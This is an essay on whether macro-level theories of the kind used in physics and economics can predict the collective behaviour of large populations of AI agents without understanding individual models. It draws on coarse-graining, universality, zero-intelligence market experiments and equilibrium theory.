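# Can macro-level theories replace an understanding of individual algorithms?

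## What would it mean to explain a system without understanding its parts?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents over eight months on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. These agents wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Each agent draws on instructions from its human creator, its earlier exchanges and whatever it reads on the site. Nobody can say how any one of them turns this material into a comment or a vote.

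Many sciences predict how a system will behave without modelling each of its parts. We can use a gas law to predict how the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day without tracking its molecules. A central bank forecasts inflation without a model of each shopper, and an epidemiologist can forecast an infection rate without a model of each patient. Molecules, shoppers, patients and AI agents are all components, or parts of a larger system. Pressure, inflation and the infection rate are aggregates, which describe the whole system. A macro-level theory relates aggregates to each other without modelling each component, and the hope is that such theories could also work for AI agents.

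### The argument and the reply

1. Some sciences explain aggregates without modelling each component.
2. They succeed because the systems they study have certain identifiable features.
3. Systems of many interacting AI agents have the same features.

If all of this holds, a macro-level theory of AI agents is possible even if we don't understand the individual programs. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) come close to asserting this in *Physics of Agents*. Based on about 10,000 simulated communities, they write that the collective behaviour of AI agents follows "compact and predictive dynamical laws". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument about single networks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons from the top down rather than tracing individual neurons and circuits.

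Premise 1 is stronger than the observation that scientists take short cuts. Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that many of the best explanations of events mention only high-level features, such as a rise in interest rates or the action of natural selection. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley, 2020) discusses a 1981 example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that suggests why. A fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the fox population is high. A more detailed one is that the rabbit passed through the capture space of a particular fox. The detailed explanation accounts for why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit, but not for why the rabbit was eaten at all. With so many foxes about, another would probably have caught it on a different path, so the size of the fox population is more useful to know for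 anyone trying to protect rabbits.

Bradley argues that the second explanation, Garfinkel's, fails because it leaves out all the foxes but one, not because it is detailed. An account that gave the positions of all 200 foxes and contrasted them with a field that holds only nine would also explain the rabbit's death. This seems right, so the example shows only that a macro explanation is better than one with part of the detail, not that it is better than one with all of it. For AI agents, the realistic alternative is a partial account, since nobody has a complete account of 185,000 agents and everything they read. Researchers can sometimes hope for a detailed account of one program, which is roughly like knowing everything about one fox.

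The conclusion follows only if the features in premise 2 are sufficient for success and someone can check for them in a new system. Plausible candidates are that the system has very many components, so that no single one matters much, and that each component keeps behaving the same way for as long as the theory is in use.

The counterargument is that premise 3, the claim that AI systems share these features, may be false even if the first two premises are true. AI agents may be adaptive, meaning that they change how they respond as they gain experience. They may also be strategic, choosing their actions based on what they expect others to do, including regulators and forecasters. Their owners also replace the model inside an agent when a better one comes out, which makes the system nonstationary, meaning that the statistical rules that govern it change over time. People, unlike gas molecules,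 also learn and act strategically, so the record of economics and epidemiology is more relevant to AI agents than the record of physics. But an AI company can change how a large share of agents behave within days by releasing an update, and nobody can change human traders that quickly.

### Two senses of "understanding an algorithm"

Much of the dispute depends on which knowledge of the parts people propose to do without. A component's response rule is what it does given its inputs, measured from outside. Its internal mechanism is how it computes the response. An observer can know the rule quite well without knowing anything about the mechanism.

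Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show how to measure a response rule. They told a small open-weight language model to act as a social media user, showed it a post, and told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows supported the post. Then they asked whether it would share the post, yes or no. They asked 200 times for each combination of post, *m* and *k*, and took the fraction of yes answers as the probability of sharing. They did not need to examine the model's internals. They could also vary one part of the situation while holding the rest fixed, more precisely than experiments on people allow.

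So opacity, in the usual sense of not knowing the internal mechanism, does not prevent anyone from building a theory of the population. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) goes further and replaces each language-model agent with a stand-in that has between two and twelve adjustable numbers, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's own decisions. Critics who point to learning, strategy and replacement are objecting that the response rule will not stay fixed. Calling the programs black boxes is a separate objection, so proponents who reply that nobody needs to look inside them have not addressed whether the rule will change.

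The proponent's claim also has a weaker version, that measured response rules can replace knowledge of internal mechanisms, and a stronger one, that aggregates are enough even without those rules. Itkin's method and Baumann and Starnini's support at most the weaker version, since both begin by questioning individual agents at some length.

Even the modest claim leaves a role for internal mechanisms. A measured rule covers only the inputs that someone varied. Baumann and Starnini point out that an agent's response can in principle depend on everything in its prompt, including its memory of past interactions, the persona its owner gave it and its incentives, and that any variable left out of the measurement could cause errors. In their simulations, a rule based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, and not on the number of contacts, wrongly predicted how far posts spread.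 They found the missing variable by testing for it. When an input has not been tested, or a situation has not arisen yet, there are no measurements to use, and knowing how the agent computes its choices might be the only way to predict what it would do. How often this matters is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between an agent that sorts invoices and one that trades.

### When the aggregates are enough

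Replacing a detailed description of a system with a few aggregates is called coarse-graining. Whether a given coarse-graining can support a macro-level theory has a precise answer. There are two ways to get from today's detailed state to tomorrow's aggregates. One can predict in detail how every component will change and then compute the aggregates. Or one can compute the aggregates first and apply the macro-level theory to those alone. The theory is exactly right if both routes always arrive at the same result. In symbols, let *x* be the detailed state, *P* the operation that computes the aggregates, *F* one step of the detailed dynamics and *G* one step of the macro-level theory. The condition is

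*P*(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(*P*(*x*)) for every detailed state *x*.

If chance plays a part, the two sides are probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes.

Suppose group B on some platform has 100 agents, and we record only that total. There are two types of agent, which look alike from outside. If both types leave with probability 0.1 in a given week, 10 agents leave on average whatever the mix, so the total is enough to predict the average loss. But if settled agents leave with probability 0.1 and restless agents with probability 0.5, the average loss is 10 for an entirely settled group, 30 for an even mix, and 50 for an entirely restless group. Because the total is 100 in every case, no formula that uses only the total can be right for all of these groups.

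The problem grows in the second week. With the even mix, on average 5 settled and 25 restless agents leave in the first week, so 45 settled and 25 restless agents remain. Of these 70, about 24% are expected to leave in the second week (4.5 settled and 12.5 restless, or 17 in total). An analyst who applied the first week's rate of 30% would have predicted 21. As the restless agents leave, the rate keeps falling towards 10%, and the analyst may well conclude that members are growing more loyal, even though no agent has changed its response rule.

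The mixed group lacks what mathematicians call strong lumpability, which requires that all the detailed states lumped under one heading have the same probability of moving to each other heading. Here, settled and restless members would need the same chance of leaving. In some systems, the probabilities of the next detailed state depend only on the present one. By a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out, the aggregates of such a system inherit this self-sufficiency from every possible starting mix if and only if the lumping is strongly lumpable. *What Is a Macrostate?* notes that merging states does not generally preserve self-sufficiency, although one can sometimes find a coarser description that has it.

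*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) lists three repairs for a theory that fails the condition: add to the aggregates, let the theory use past values as well as present ones, or accept an approximation. In group B, the obvious repair is to count settled and restless agents separately, and a theory with these two totals meets the condition. If the types are impossible to tell apart, the theory can use the fall in the leaving rate over several weeks as some evidence about the mix. Neither repair requires knowing why restless agents are restless. The aggregates only have to separate components whose response rules differ in ways that matter to the outcome, which takes much less than an understanding of each program.

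*Software in the natural world* (2024) uses the term "information closure" for the case in which the best predictions of the macro level need only macro-level information. One can test for this by giving a forecaster the detailed data and checking whether forecasts of the aggregates improve. A list of every member's type would not help the forecaster if all members had the same 0.1 probability of leaving, but it would help a lot if the probability were 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other.

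Real systems rarely meet the condition exactly, so it matters how large the gap between the two routes is. Itkin argues that this depends chiefly on what each agent perceives. If all agents react to the same population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, a single average agent can represent them all, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents gives a tenth of the error. If agents react to private signals or to their own neighbours, the error can stop shrinking however large the population gets. Suppose agents sell whenever they perceive a price fall of more than 5%, and half of them perceive a fall of 2% and half a fall of 7%. The average perceived fall is 4.5%, so an average agent would hold, but half the population sells. Itkin proves versions of these results only for simplified societies of agents, and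 treats the general scheme as a heuristic.

### Four jobs for a theory

Whether a macro-level theory is good enough depends on what it is used for. It may be used to describe a pattern, forecast under unchanged conditions, predict the effect of an intervention, or warn of rare disasters. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that the theory will succeed at the next.

Description requires the least understanding of a system's parts. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a Moltbook post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier research had found for activity on Twitter. They didn't need to model any agent to establish this, and the pattern is in the data whatever its cause.

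Forecasting under unchanged conditions needs more, though less than the strict condition. The theorem requires a rule that works from every possible starting mix, but a forecaster only needs one that works for the mixes that actually occur. If new arrivals kept group B at an even mix of settled and restless agents, the crude rule that 30% leave each week would keep working, and the forecaster would not need to know that the two types exist.

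Interventions remove this protection. Imagine that both types have always left with probability 0.1, so the total has given good forecasts for years. The platform then introduces a fee, which settled agents ignore but which raises restless agents' probability of leaving to 0.5. Out of 100 members, anywhere between 10 and 50 now leave on average, and the membership records can't be used to narrow that range because the two types had always behaved the same way. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* states, "Observational closure does not guarantee interventional closure." A theory meant to guide a regulator or a platform owner has to satisfy the coarse-graining condition under each intervention they are considering, as well as under the conditions that produced the data. That is much harder to check. The difference between measuring a response rule and understanding a mechanism also begins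 to matter here, because nobody has measured how the agents respond to the fee.

Rare disasters are harder still, partly for lack of data. If a platform had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse on any given day, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no collapse in 250 days, about the length of the Moltbook record. A theory could fit every day of such a record and still be useless for predicting the event that matters most. Averages make this worse. Itkin, drawing on economic models with many kinds of household, cautions that a single average is often enough for ordinary behaviour but misses the extremes. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related objection to attempts to explain a single network neuron by neuron, arguing that short explanations lose the unusual cases where risks often arise. Their objection applies at least as strongly to a theory that reduces a whole population of agents to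 a few totals.

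## Why can physics ignore most facts about individual particles?

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can predict its pressure from its density and temperature. Several mechanisms make this possible, and they don't all need the same conditions. Anyone who compares AI agents to particles therefore has to say which mechanism they think also applies to agents.

### Averaging

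Take an aggregate that is the sum of *N* independent parts. Each part has an average value μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far it typically strays from that average. The average of the sum is *N*μ, but its standard deviation is only σ√*N*, because some parts are above average while others are below. The fluctuation relative to the total is therefore

σ√*N* / (*N*μ) = (σ/μ) × 1/√*N*.

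Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, applies this to a gas. If a small volume holds 100 molecules on average, a count will typically be off by about 10, or 10%. With 1,000,000 molecules, it will typically be off by about 1,000, or 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, a total across 185,000 independent agents, about as many as were active on Moltbook, would typically fluctuate by around 0.2% if each agent's contribution varied by about as much as its average. So there are probably enough agents for a macro-level theory, but they may not be independent enough.

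Averaging can also produce a law that no single part obeys. Schrödinger's example is a dye, potassium permanganate, dissolved unevenly in water. Each dye molecule wanders at random, with no tendency to leave crowded regions. But more molecules start on the crowded side of any dividing line, so more cross from that side, and the dye spreads until it is even. The equation for this spreading is very accurate for a glass of water but useless for five molecules.

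### Conservation and equilibrium

Averaging explains why aggregates are steady, but not why a few of them are enough to describe a system. For a gas in a sealed container, a few are enough because collisions scramble almost all the details of its initial state, including each molecule's position and direction, but can't change the number of molecules or the total energy. Once the gas reaches equilibrium, meaning that its aggregates have stopped changing, its other aggregates depend only on those two totals and the volume of the container.

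Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, starts from the rule that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs gave for this state. The probability of a detailed arrangement *c* of the particles is

ρ(*c*) = e^(−*H*(*c*)/*T*) / *Z*,

where *H*(*c*) is the energy of the arrangement, *T* is the temperature in units of energy, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two arrangements with the same energy are equally likely, whatever else distinguishes them. For a thin gas, whose molecules hardly interact, the pressure is then *p* = *TN*/*V*, with *N* the number of molecules and *V* the volume.

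Describing denser fluids takes slightly more detail. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added two numbers for each substance, one for the space its molecules take up and one for the attraction between them. His equation is not very accurate, but Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used it to extrapolate from measurements on warmer helium and design the first apparatus to liquefy the gas. The extrapolation worked because cooling helium does not change the size of its atoms or the attraction between them.

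I doubt that this mechanism has much of a counterpart among AI agents.

An agent can pass an opinion to a thousand readers and still hold it, so the total amount of opinion in a conversation is not fixed, unlike the total energy of a sealed gas.

### A magnet in one equation

The parts considered so far hardly influence each other, but the atoms in a magnet do. Each atom has a spin, which in the simplest model points either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disturbs the alignment. For a single spin in a magnetic field *h*, Gibbs's rule gives an average value of tanh(*h*/*T*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

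With many spins, each one feels its neighbours as well as the outside field, and the neighbours keep fluctuating. Pierre Weiss simplified the problem by replacing the neighbours' actual values with their average. The result is a mean-field model, in which each component responds to the average of all the others:

*m* = tanh((*Jm* + *h*)/*T*).

Here *m* is the average spin, from −1 (all down) to 1 (all up). The combined strength of the neighbours' influence is *J*, the outside field is *h* and the temperature is *T*, all in units of energy. The average appears on both sides of the equation because each spin depends on the average, which is itself calculated from the spins.

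If *J* = 1, *h* = 0 and the spins start with a slight upward tilt, *m* = 0.1, the outcome depends on *T*. At *T* = 2, putting 0.1 into the right-hand side gives about 0.05, putting that back in gives 0.025, and the tilt shrinks towards 0. At *T* = 0.5, the same steps give 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and *m* settles at about 0.96, with 98% of the spins pointing up. The threshold is *T* = 1, because each round multiplies a small tilt by roughly *J*/*T*. Near the threshold, a modest change in *T* reorders the system, although each spin still follows the same rule: *m* settles at 0 when *T* = 1.05 and at about 0.38 when *T* = 0.95.

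If the spins start with a slight tilt downwards, they settle at −0.96 instead. The equation predicts how strongly the spins will align but not in which direction, and Kadanoff notes that in practice a small stray field usually determines the direction. Some researchers now fit magnet models to groups of AI agents, with up and down standing for two opinions, and which opinion most agents adopt could matter a great deal.

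The mean-field model of a magnet also makes two wrong predictions. It predicts that spins arranged along a line will align at low temperatures. They don't, because heat always breaks the chain somewhere, and on a line there is no way around a break. The model also predicts that just below the critical temperature, the magnetization *m* grows as the distance from that temperature to the power 1/2, while experiments give a power of about 1/3. If the distance shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the predicted magnetization shrinks by a factor of about 32, but the measured magnetization shrinks by a factor of about 10. Van der Waals knew of the same mismatch in fluids. According to Kadanoff, hardly anyone pursued it for decades, since no available theory gave any power other than 1/2.

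### Universality

The mean-field model fails near the threshold because fluctuations there stop averaging out. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) contrasts this with ordinary flowing water, where atomic fluctuations cancel over larger distances and simple equations describe the flow. At a pressure of 218 atmospheres and the right temperature, the distinction between water and steam disappears. Near this critical point, drops and bubbles of every size mix together and the fluid turns milky. Problems with so many scales can rarely be simulated in full. Wilson estimated that simulating the atmosphere down to its millimetre-sized eddies would need about 10²⁵ grid points.

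The alternative is to average in stages. Kadanoff proposed a version of this in the 1960s and describes it in *Theories of Matter* (2010). For example, his method divides a square of 81 spins into nine blocks of nine, replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins do, and works out how strongly the new spins influence each other. It then repeats these steps on the new spins. Wilson's version, the renormalization group, keeps track of every kind of influence the spins could have on each other and repeats the procedure indefinitely.

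Each round multiplies certain combinations of these influences by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 3 for one combination and 1/3 for another. After five rounds, the first has grown 243-fold and the second has shrunk to 1/243. Physicists call the growing combinations relevant and the shrinking ones irrelevant. For the simple magnet, only the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature are relevant. Most details of the forces between atoms belong to the shrinking combinations, so they have no effect on how the magnet behaves at large scales near its critical point.

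This is why there is universality, in which systems with different components share large-scale behaviour. Boiling fluids and magnets with a single preferred axis follow power laws with the same exponents near their critical points, although their parts have little in common.

However, universality describes only how a system behaves near its critical point, not where that point is. Water and carbon dioxide follow the same pattern, but water's critical temperature is about 374°C and carbon dioxide's is about 31°C because their molecules differ. Someone who wants to keep a system from suddenly reordering would usually rather know where the threshold is than what happens very close to it.

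In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone can start from those laws and reconstruct the behaviour of large systems. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of the rate, and nobody has observed a sugar molecule doing it, although the laws treat both of its orientations alike. A large system can remain in one of several equally permitted states for longer than the age of the universe. Physicists also had every basic law needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it.

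Anderson's argument shows that knowledge of the parts is often not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. He thought analysing systems into their parts was fruitful. He also warned that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and in "truly complex cultural and biological ones".

### Why a few combinations of parameters are often enough

Renormalization works for systems with a convenient structure. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, argue that something similar happens much more widely. They ask how much a model's predictions change when someone alters its parameters slightly. If θ stands for the parameters, the answer takes the form

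*ds*² = Σ *g*<sub>μν</sub> *d*θ<sup>μ</sup> *d*θ<sup>ν</sup>,

where *ds* measures how easily data could distinguish the altered model from the original, and the table of numbers *g* is the Fisher information matrix. Analysing this matrix separates "stiff" combinations of parameters, which strongly affect the predictions, from "sloppy" ones, which barely do.

The first example is a particle hopping along a line. Seven parameters give its probabilities of staying put or moving up to three sites in either direction. After one step, all seven matter equally. After many steps, the outcome depends almost entirely on three combinations of them: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread. If particles can't appear or vanish and neither direction is favoured, only the spreading rate is left.

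For example, particles might hop along a line of sites under either of two rules. Under rule A, a particle always moves one site, left or right with equal probability. Under rule B, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with equal probability. The rules are easy to tell apart after one step, because rule B leaves most particles where they started and rule A leaves none there. But both have zero drift and the same spreading rate, and after 100 steps each has about 73% of its particles within ten sites of the start.

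The second example is a magnet with 13 parameters, which Machta and colleagues simulated on a grid of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point. They then observed fewer of the spins at each stage. Two combinations of parameters, those corresponding to temperature and outside field, stayed important, while the rest became less so. Machta and colleagues report similar differences in importance in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. In many such models, some combinations matter at least 100,000 times less than the most important one, and inferring them would take at least ten billion times as much data.

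These results suggest that a forecaster can get most parameters badly wrong and still predict well, which is encouraging for macro-level theories. But the hierarchy depends on what someone observes. Machta and colleagues found no hierarchy at the microscopic scale, and they expect none in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. They add that many fields lack the clear gap between small and large scales that lets physicists derive the simpler theory systematically.

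If someone intervened by blocking every jump longer than one site, particles that follow rule A would carry on as before, but particles that follow rule B would stop moving altogether. The earlier data on spreading would be almost no help in predicting which would happen. The same problem arose with the fee that only restless agents responded to.

### What these results require

Not every result needs all of the following conditions, but between them they rely on:

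- many parts, none of which dominates the total
- weak dependence between the parts
- rules that stay fixed
- enough time for the system to settle
- parts that do not react to the theory.

Physicists can relax most of these conditions if they study some components in detail. Suppose one trader accounts for a tenth of all trades in a market, and her volume typically varies by half from day to day. Total volume then varies by about 5%, however many small traders there are. An analyst can handle this by modeling her separately and averaging the rest. Living things are an extreme case because, as Schrödinger points out, very small groups of atoms in the chromosomes, too few for statistical laws to apply, control an organism's large-scale features. Averages over all the atoms in an egg would not reveal whether it will become a black cock or a speckled hen.

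Dependence between parts matters little if it is local. If a million parts move in lockstep in groups of 100, their average fluctuates like that of 10,000 independent parts, by about 1% instead of 0.1%. Dependence that spans the whole system is much worse. If each part has standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the average never falls below σ√*r*, however many parts there are. With a correlation of 0.01, the average of a million parts is no steadier than that of about 100 independent ones, and AI agents that run on the same model may well be more correlated than that. Sometimes the theory can include the common influence as another aggregate, as the mean-field magnet does with *m*. Near a critical point even this approach fails, and physicists need renormalization, which is harder and yields fewer predictions.

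The theory can still work when the rules change, as long as they change slowly compared with the time the system takes to settle. The theorist then has to keep measuring the rules, and near a threshold a small error in measurement can make the prediction very wrong. With *T* = 1 and no outside field, the magnet has *m* = 0 if *J* is 0.95 and about 0.37 if *J* is 1.05.

A system that has not reached equilibrium needs a theory with more variables. In a river or the atmosphere, each small region is close to equilibrium even though the whole is not, so physicists can describe it with a temperature and pressure that vary from place to place. This works less well for glasses, which explore only a small, slowly growing part of their possible arrangements. Their properties therefore continue to depend on their history, and Kadanoff wrote in 2009 that physicists did not understand this behaviour.

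Molecules behave the same way whether or not anyone has published the gas law, so physics offers no experience with parts that react to the theory. In principle, a theorist could treat the published forecast as one more influence on each component, much like *h* in the magnet equation. But the theorist would need to know how the components respond to forecasts, and that response would have to stay the same after the components had some experience with forecasts.

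### The facts that physics cannot leave out

Physicists still need certain microscopic facts to choose the right theory. One is the system's dimension, which determines how many routes an influence can take through it. Spins on a line never align above absolute zero. In the simple magnet, *m* grows below the threshold with a power of 1/8 on a flat sheet and about 1/3 in a solid block. Wilson explains that the mean-field value of 1/2 would be correct in a world with more than four dimensions.

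The range of the forces matters too. *Theories of Matter* notes that mean-field theory works well when each particle interacts directly with many others, as in the superconductors that physicists studied up to the 1980s. Symmetry also matters. Spins that can point anywhere in a plane follow the same pattern as superfluid helium, but a different one from spins that can only point up or down.

The objection is correct, but these facts are few, and they concern how parts influence each other more than how each part works inside. For AI agents, the corresponding facts might be how many others each agent reads, whether everyone reads the same feed, and whether agents treat two options alike when someone swaps the labels. An observer could measure all of these without looking inside the programs.

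Knowing which facts belong on the list is harder. Lev Landau's general theory of 1937 included symmetry but missed the role of dimension. No theory accounted for both until Wilson's work around 1971, almost a century after van der Waals. Candidates for AI agents, such as Itkin's emphasis on what each agent perceives, have been tested far less. Physicists also had time to search, because the rules that magnets follow did not change between 1873 and 1971.

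## When do market rules matter more than the traders?

Traders learn and plan, unlike spins and molecules, yet economists have found a few market outcomes that hardly depend on how the traders think. The simplest is the law of demand. When the price of bread rises, people buy less of it. Textbooks derive this law from shoppers who each pick the best bundle they can afford. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that shoppers who pick at random would obey it too, because the same money buys fewer loaves at a higher price.

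Peck (2006) puts the argument into one formula. A shopper with income *I* spends a fraction α of it on bread, at price *p* per loaf, and the rest on other things. She buys α*I*/*p* loaves. If α varies at random from shopper to shopper, average demand is

(average of α) × *I*/*p*.

In Becker's case, shoppers are equally likely to spend any fraction of their money on bread, so on average they spend half. If each has £100, average demand is 25 loaves at £2 and 12.5 loaves at £4. An individual can still buy more at the higher price. Someone who spends 10% of her money on bread at £2 and 80% at £4 goes from 5 loaves to 20. But with 1,000 shoppers, random differences between individuals typically move the average by only about 2%. Peck points out that this average is exactly what one standard type of utility-maximizing consumer would buy, so we can't tell from the averages alone whether anyone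 is maximizing utility.

The result holds only if the average fraction stays roughly the same when the price changes. If a price rise makes people fear a shortage, and the average fraction goes from 0.3 to 0.7, demand rises from 15 loaves to 17.5 even though the price has doubled. Becker's shoppers also take prices as given. As Econlib recounts, Israel Kirzner replied in the same year that not everyone in a market can take prices as given, so at least some people must be acting with a purpose.

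### Random traders

An experiment from around 1989 casts doubt on whether the people who set prices need much purpose. It used a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a sale takes place when a bid meets an ask. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes running one with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Six sellers had private costs and six buyers had private values for an unnamed good. None of the students knew that supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, but prices soon settled in the low eighties.

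Sunder then had each student write a program to trade in their place. The programs had little in common, and prices fluctuated more, but they again settled in the range from $82 to $86. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line program. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value. The program has no memory and does not learn. It only avoids losses. A market of 12 copies also traded close to the predicted price and was about as efficient as the market of students.

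Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60, a sale creates a $40 gain at any price. If a buyer who values it at $70 gets it instead, $30 of this gain is lost. The random traders achieved about 99% of the possible gains. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found several, but none that changed the result.

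Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these "zero-intelligence" traders with people. They also tested random traders that could buy above their value or sell below their cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiency, in percent, for five markets with different supply and demand:

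| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Part of the explanation is the order in which traders leave the market. Buyers with high values tend to bid more, and sellers with low costs tend to ask for less, so these traders usually trade and leave first. The remaining traders have values and costs closer to the equilibrium price, so the range of possible prices narrows.

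The rules also limit how much a mistake can cost. Suppose a seller with no costs offers one item. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some smaller amount β. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large enough crowd, somebody will bid almost β, so the first buyer loses whenever her bid is below β, which happens with probability β. The loss in value is then 1 − β, and the expected loss is

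β(1 − β),

which is never more than ¼. If the others value the item at very little, they rarely win, and if they value it at almost 1, it hardly matters that they do. Efficiency therefore can't fall below 75% on average, although none of the bidders is trying to achieve this.

Sunder uses calculations like this one to rank the rules. If the organizer hands the item to someone at random, efficiency can be close to zero. Binding bids and priority for the highest bid raise the minimum to 75%, and allowing sellers to make offers too raises it to 81%. The 81% figure assumes that traders can keep making offers. With only one round it falls to 50%, because a random bid exceeds a random ask only half the time.

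### What the random traders leave open

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the no-loss condition is not a market rule. Gode and Sunder call it a budget constraint, but a buyer can bring more money to a market than the item is worth to her. The organizers don't know what it is worth to her, so they can't stop her from overpaying, and she has to avoid the loss herself.

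This objection seems right. The experiment shows that the market rules combined with one very simple response rule are enough for high efficiency, not that the market rules are enough by themselves. This could matter for AI agents that shop for other people. An agent that misunderstands what its owner wants may buy at a loss without noticing, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds of random trader in the table.

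Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge in these markets. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with simulated traders that used past offers to estimate how likely a new one was to succeed. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium if supply and demand are asymmetric. They also designed traders that adjust their profit margins after seeing other offers. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, these traders' profits were in some cases about ten times closer to the equilibrium prediction than the random traders' were. So the rules largely determine the total gain but have much less influence on who gets it.

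Even the total depends more on the traders than the table suggests. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that the random traders keep drawing new prices. Without that assumption, avoiding losses is no longer enough for high efficiency, and learning increases efficiency sharply, whereas it slightly reduces efficiency in the original version.

Cleverer traders can also make a market less efficient. In 1990, 30 programs competed in the Santa Fe Institute's double auction tournament. The winner, Todd Kaplan's program, waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once the bid and the ask were close. When the researchers let profitable programs multiply, Kaplan's became the majority and efficiency fell. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* found that a market of "smart" traders became more efficient when the traders lost some of their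 privileges.

Random traders are also unlikely to stay in a market for long. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find strategies that earn more than random traders when trading against them. Owners of random traders would presumably switch to these more profitable strategies.

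### Random orders on a real exchange

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, applied a similar idea to the London Stock Exchange. In their model, impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Patient traders name a price limit and wait in a queue, and sometimes they cancel. All of this happens at random, at constant average rates. The model predicts the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices:

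spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4)), with ε = σδ/μ.

Here μ is the rate of immediate orders, α is the rate at which new orders join the queue per unit of price, δ is the rate of cancellation and σ is the size of an order. Immediate orders use up the queue, and orders that join it refill it. If α doubles and nothing else changes, the predicted spread halves. A second formula gives the price diffusion rate, which measures how quickly the price wanders. Doubling α cuts the predicted diffusion rate to a quarter.

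Farmer and colleagues built the model before they looked at the data, which covered 11 stocks over 434 trading days and about six million orders and cancellations. They measured the rates for each stock and compared the model's predictions with what had happened. The model explained 96% of the variance in spreads between stocks and 76% of the variance in diffusion rates. Their only free choice was the range of prices within which to count orders.

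This is impressive for a model without any strategy, though the test only compares averages for 11 stocks. The model predicts the spread from a given flow of orders, which Farmer and colleagues compare to the gas law, and doesn't forecast future spreads. They left the question of why the flow varies for later work, and expected it to be much harder. The model's prices also reverse direction so often that a trader could profit from the reversals, which isn't possible on the real exchange.

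The formulas suggest that regulators could make prices less volatile by rewarding traders who wait in the queue. The formulas give the effect of a longer queue, but not how many traders the reward would attract or how those traders would behave. Predicting that requires knowing the traders' response rules.

### Rational people, unpredictable totals

Becker's shoppers had fixed incomes. In a whole economy, people earn their incomes by selling things, so a change in prices also changes what they can spend. Suppose farmers own 10 sacks of wheat, weavers own 10 rolls of cloth, and everyone wants the two goods in equal amounts. If a sack costs the same as a roll, each group ends up with five of each. If a sack costs three times as much, the farmers are richer and end up with 7.5 of each, and the weavers get 2.5. Supply equals demand for both goods at either price, and at any other price, so supply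 and demand do not determine the price even though everyone is perfectly rational.

If the same people spent their budgets at random, half on each good on average, supply and demand would balance only when a sack cost the same as a roll. Random behaviour can therefore produce a more definite aggregate outcome than rational behaviour.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general this problem is. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount by which planned purchases of each good exceed its supply at given prices. Almost any continuous relationship between prices and excess demand can arise from the combined choices of some group of rational consumers, with no more consumers than goods, except perhaps when some price is close to zero. The only conditions are that excess demand depends on relative prices alone and that the total value of what people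 plan to buy equals the total value of what they plan to sell.

The theorem shows that individual rationality isn't enough to guarantee a single stable equilibrium, so an economist who wants one also has to assume something about how tastes and incomes vary across the population. This doesn't imply that real economies are erratic.

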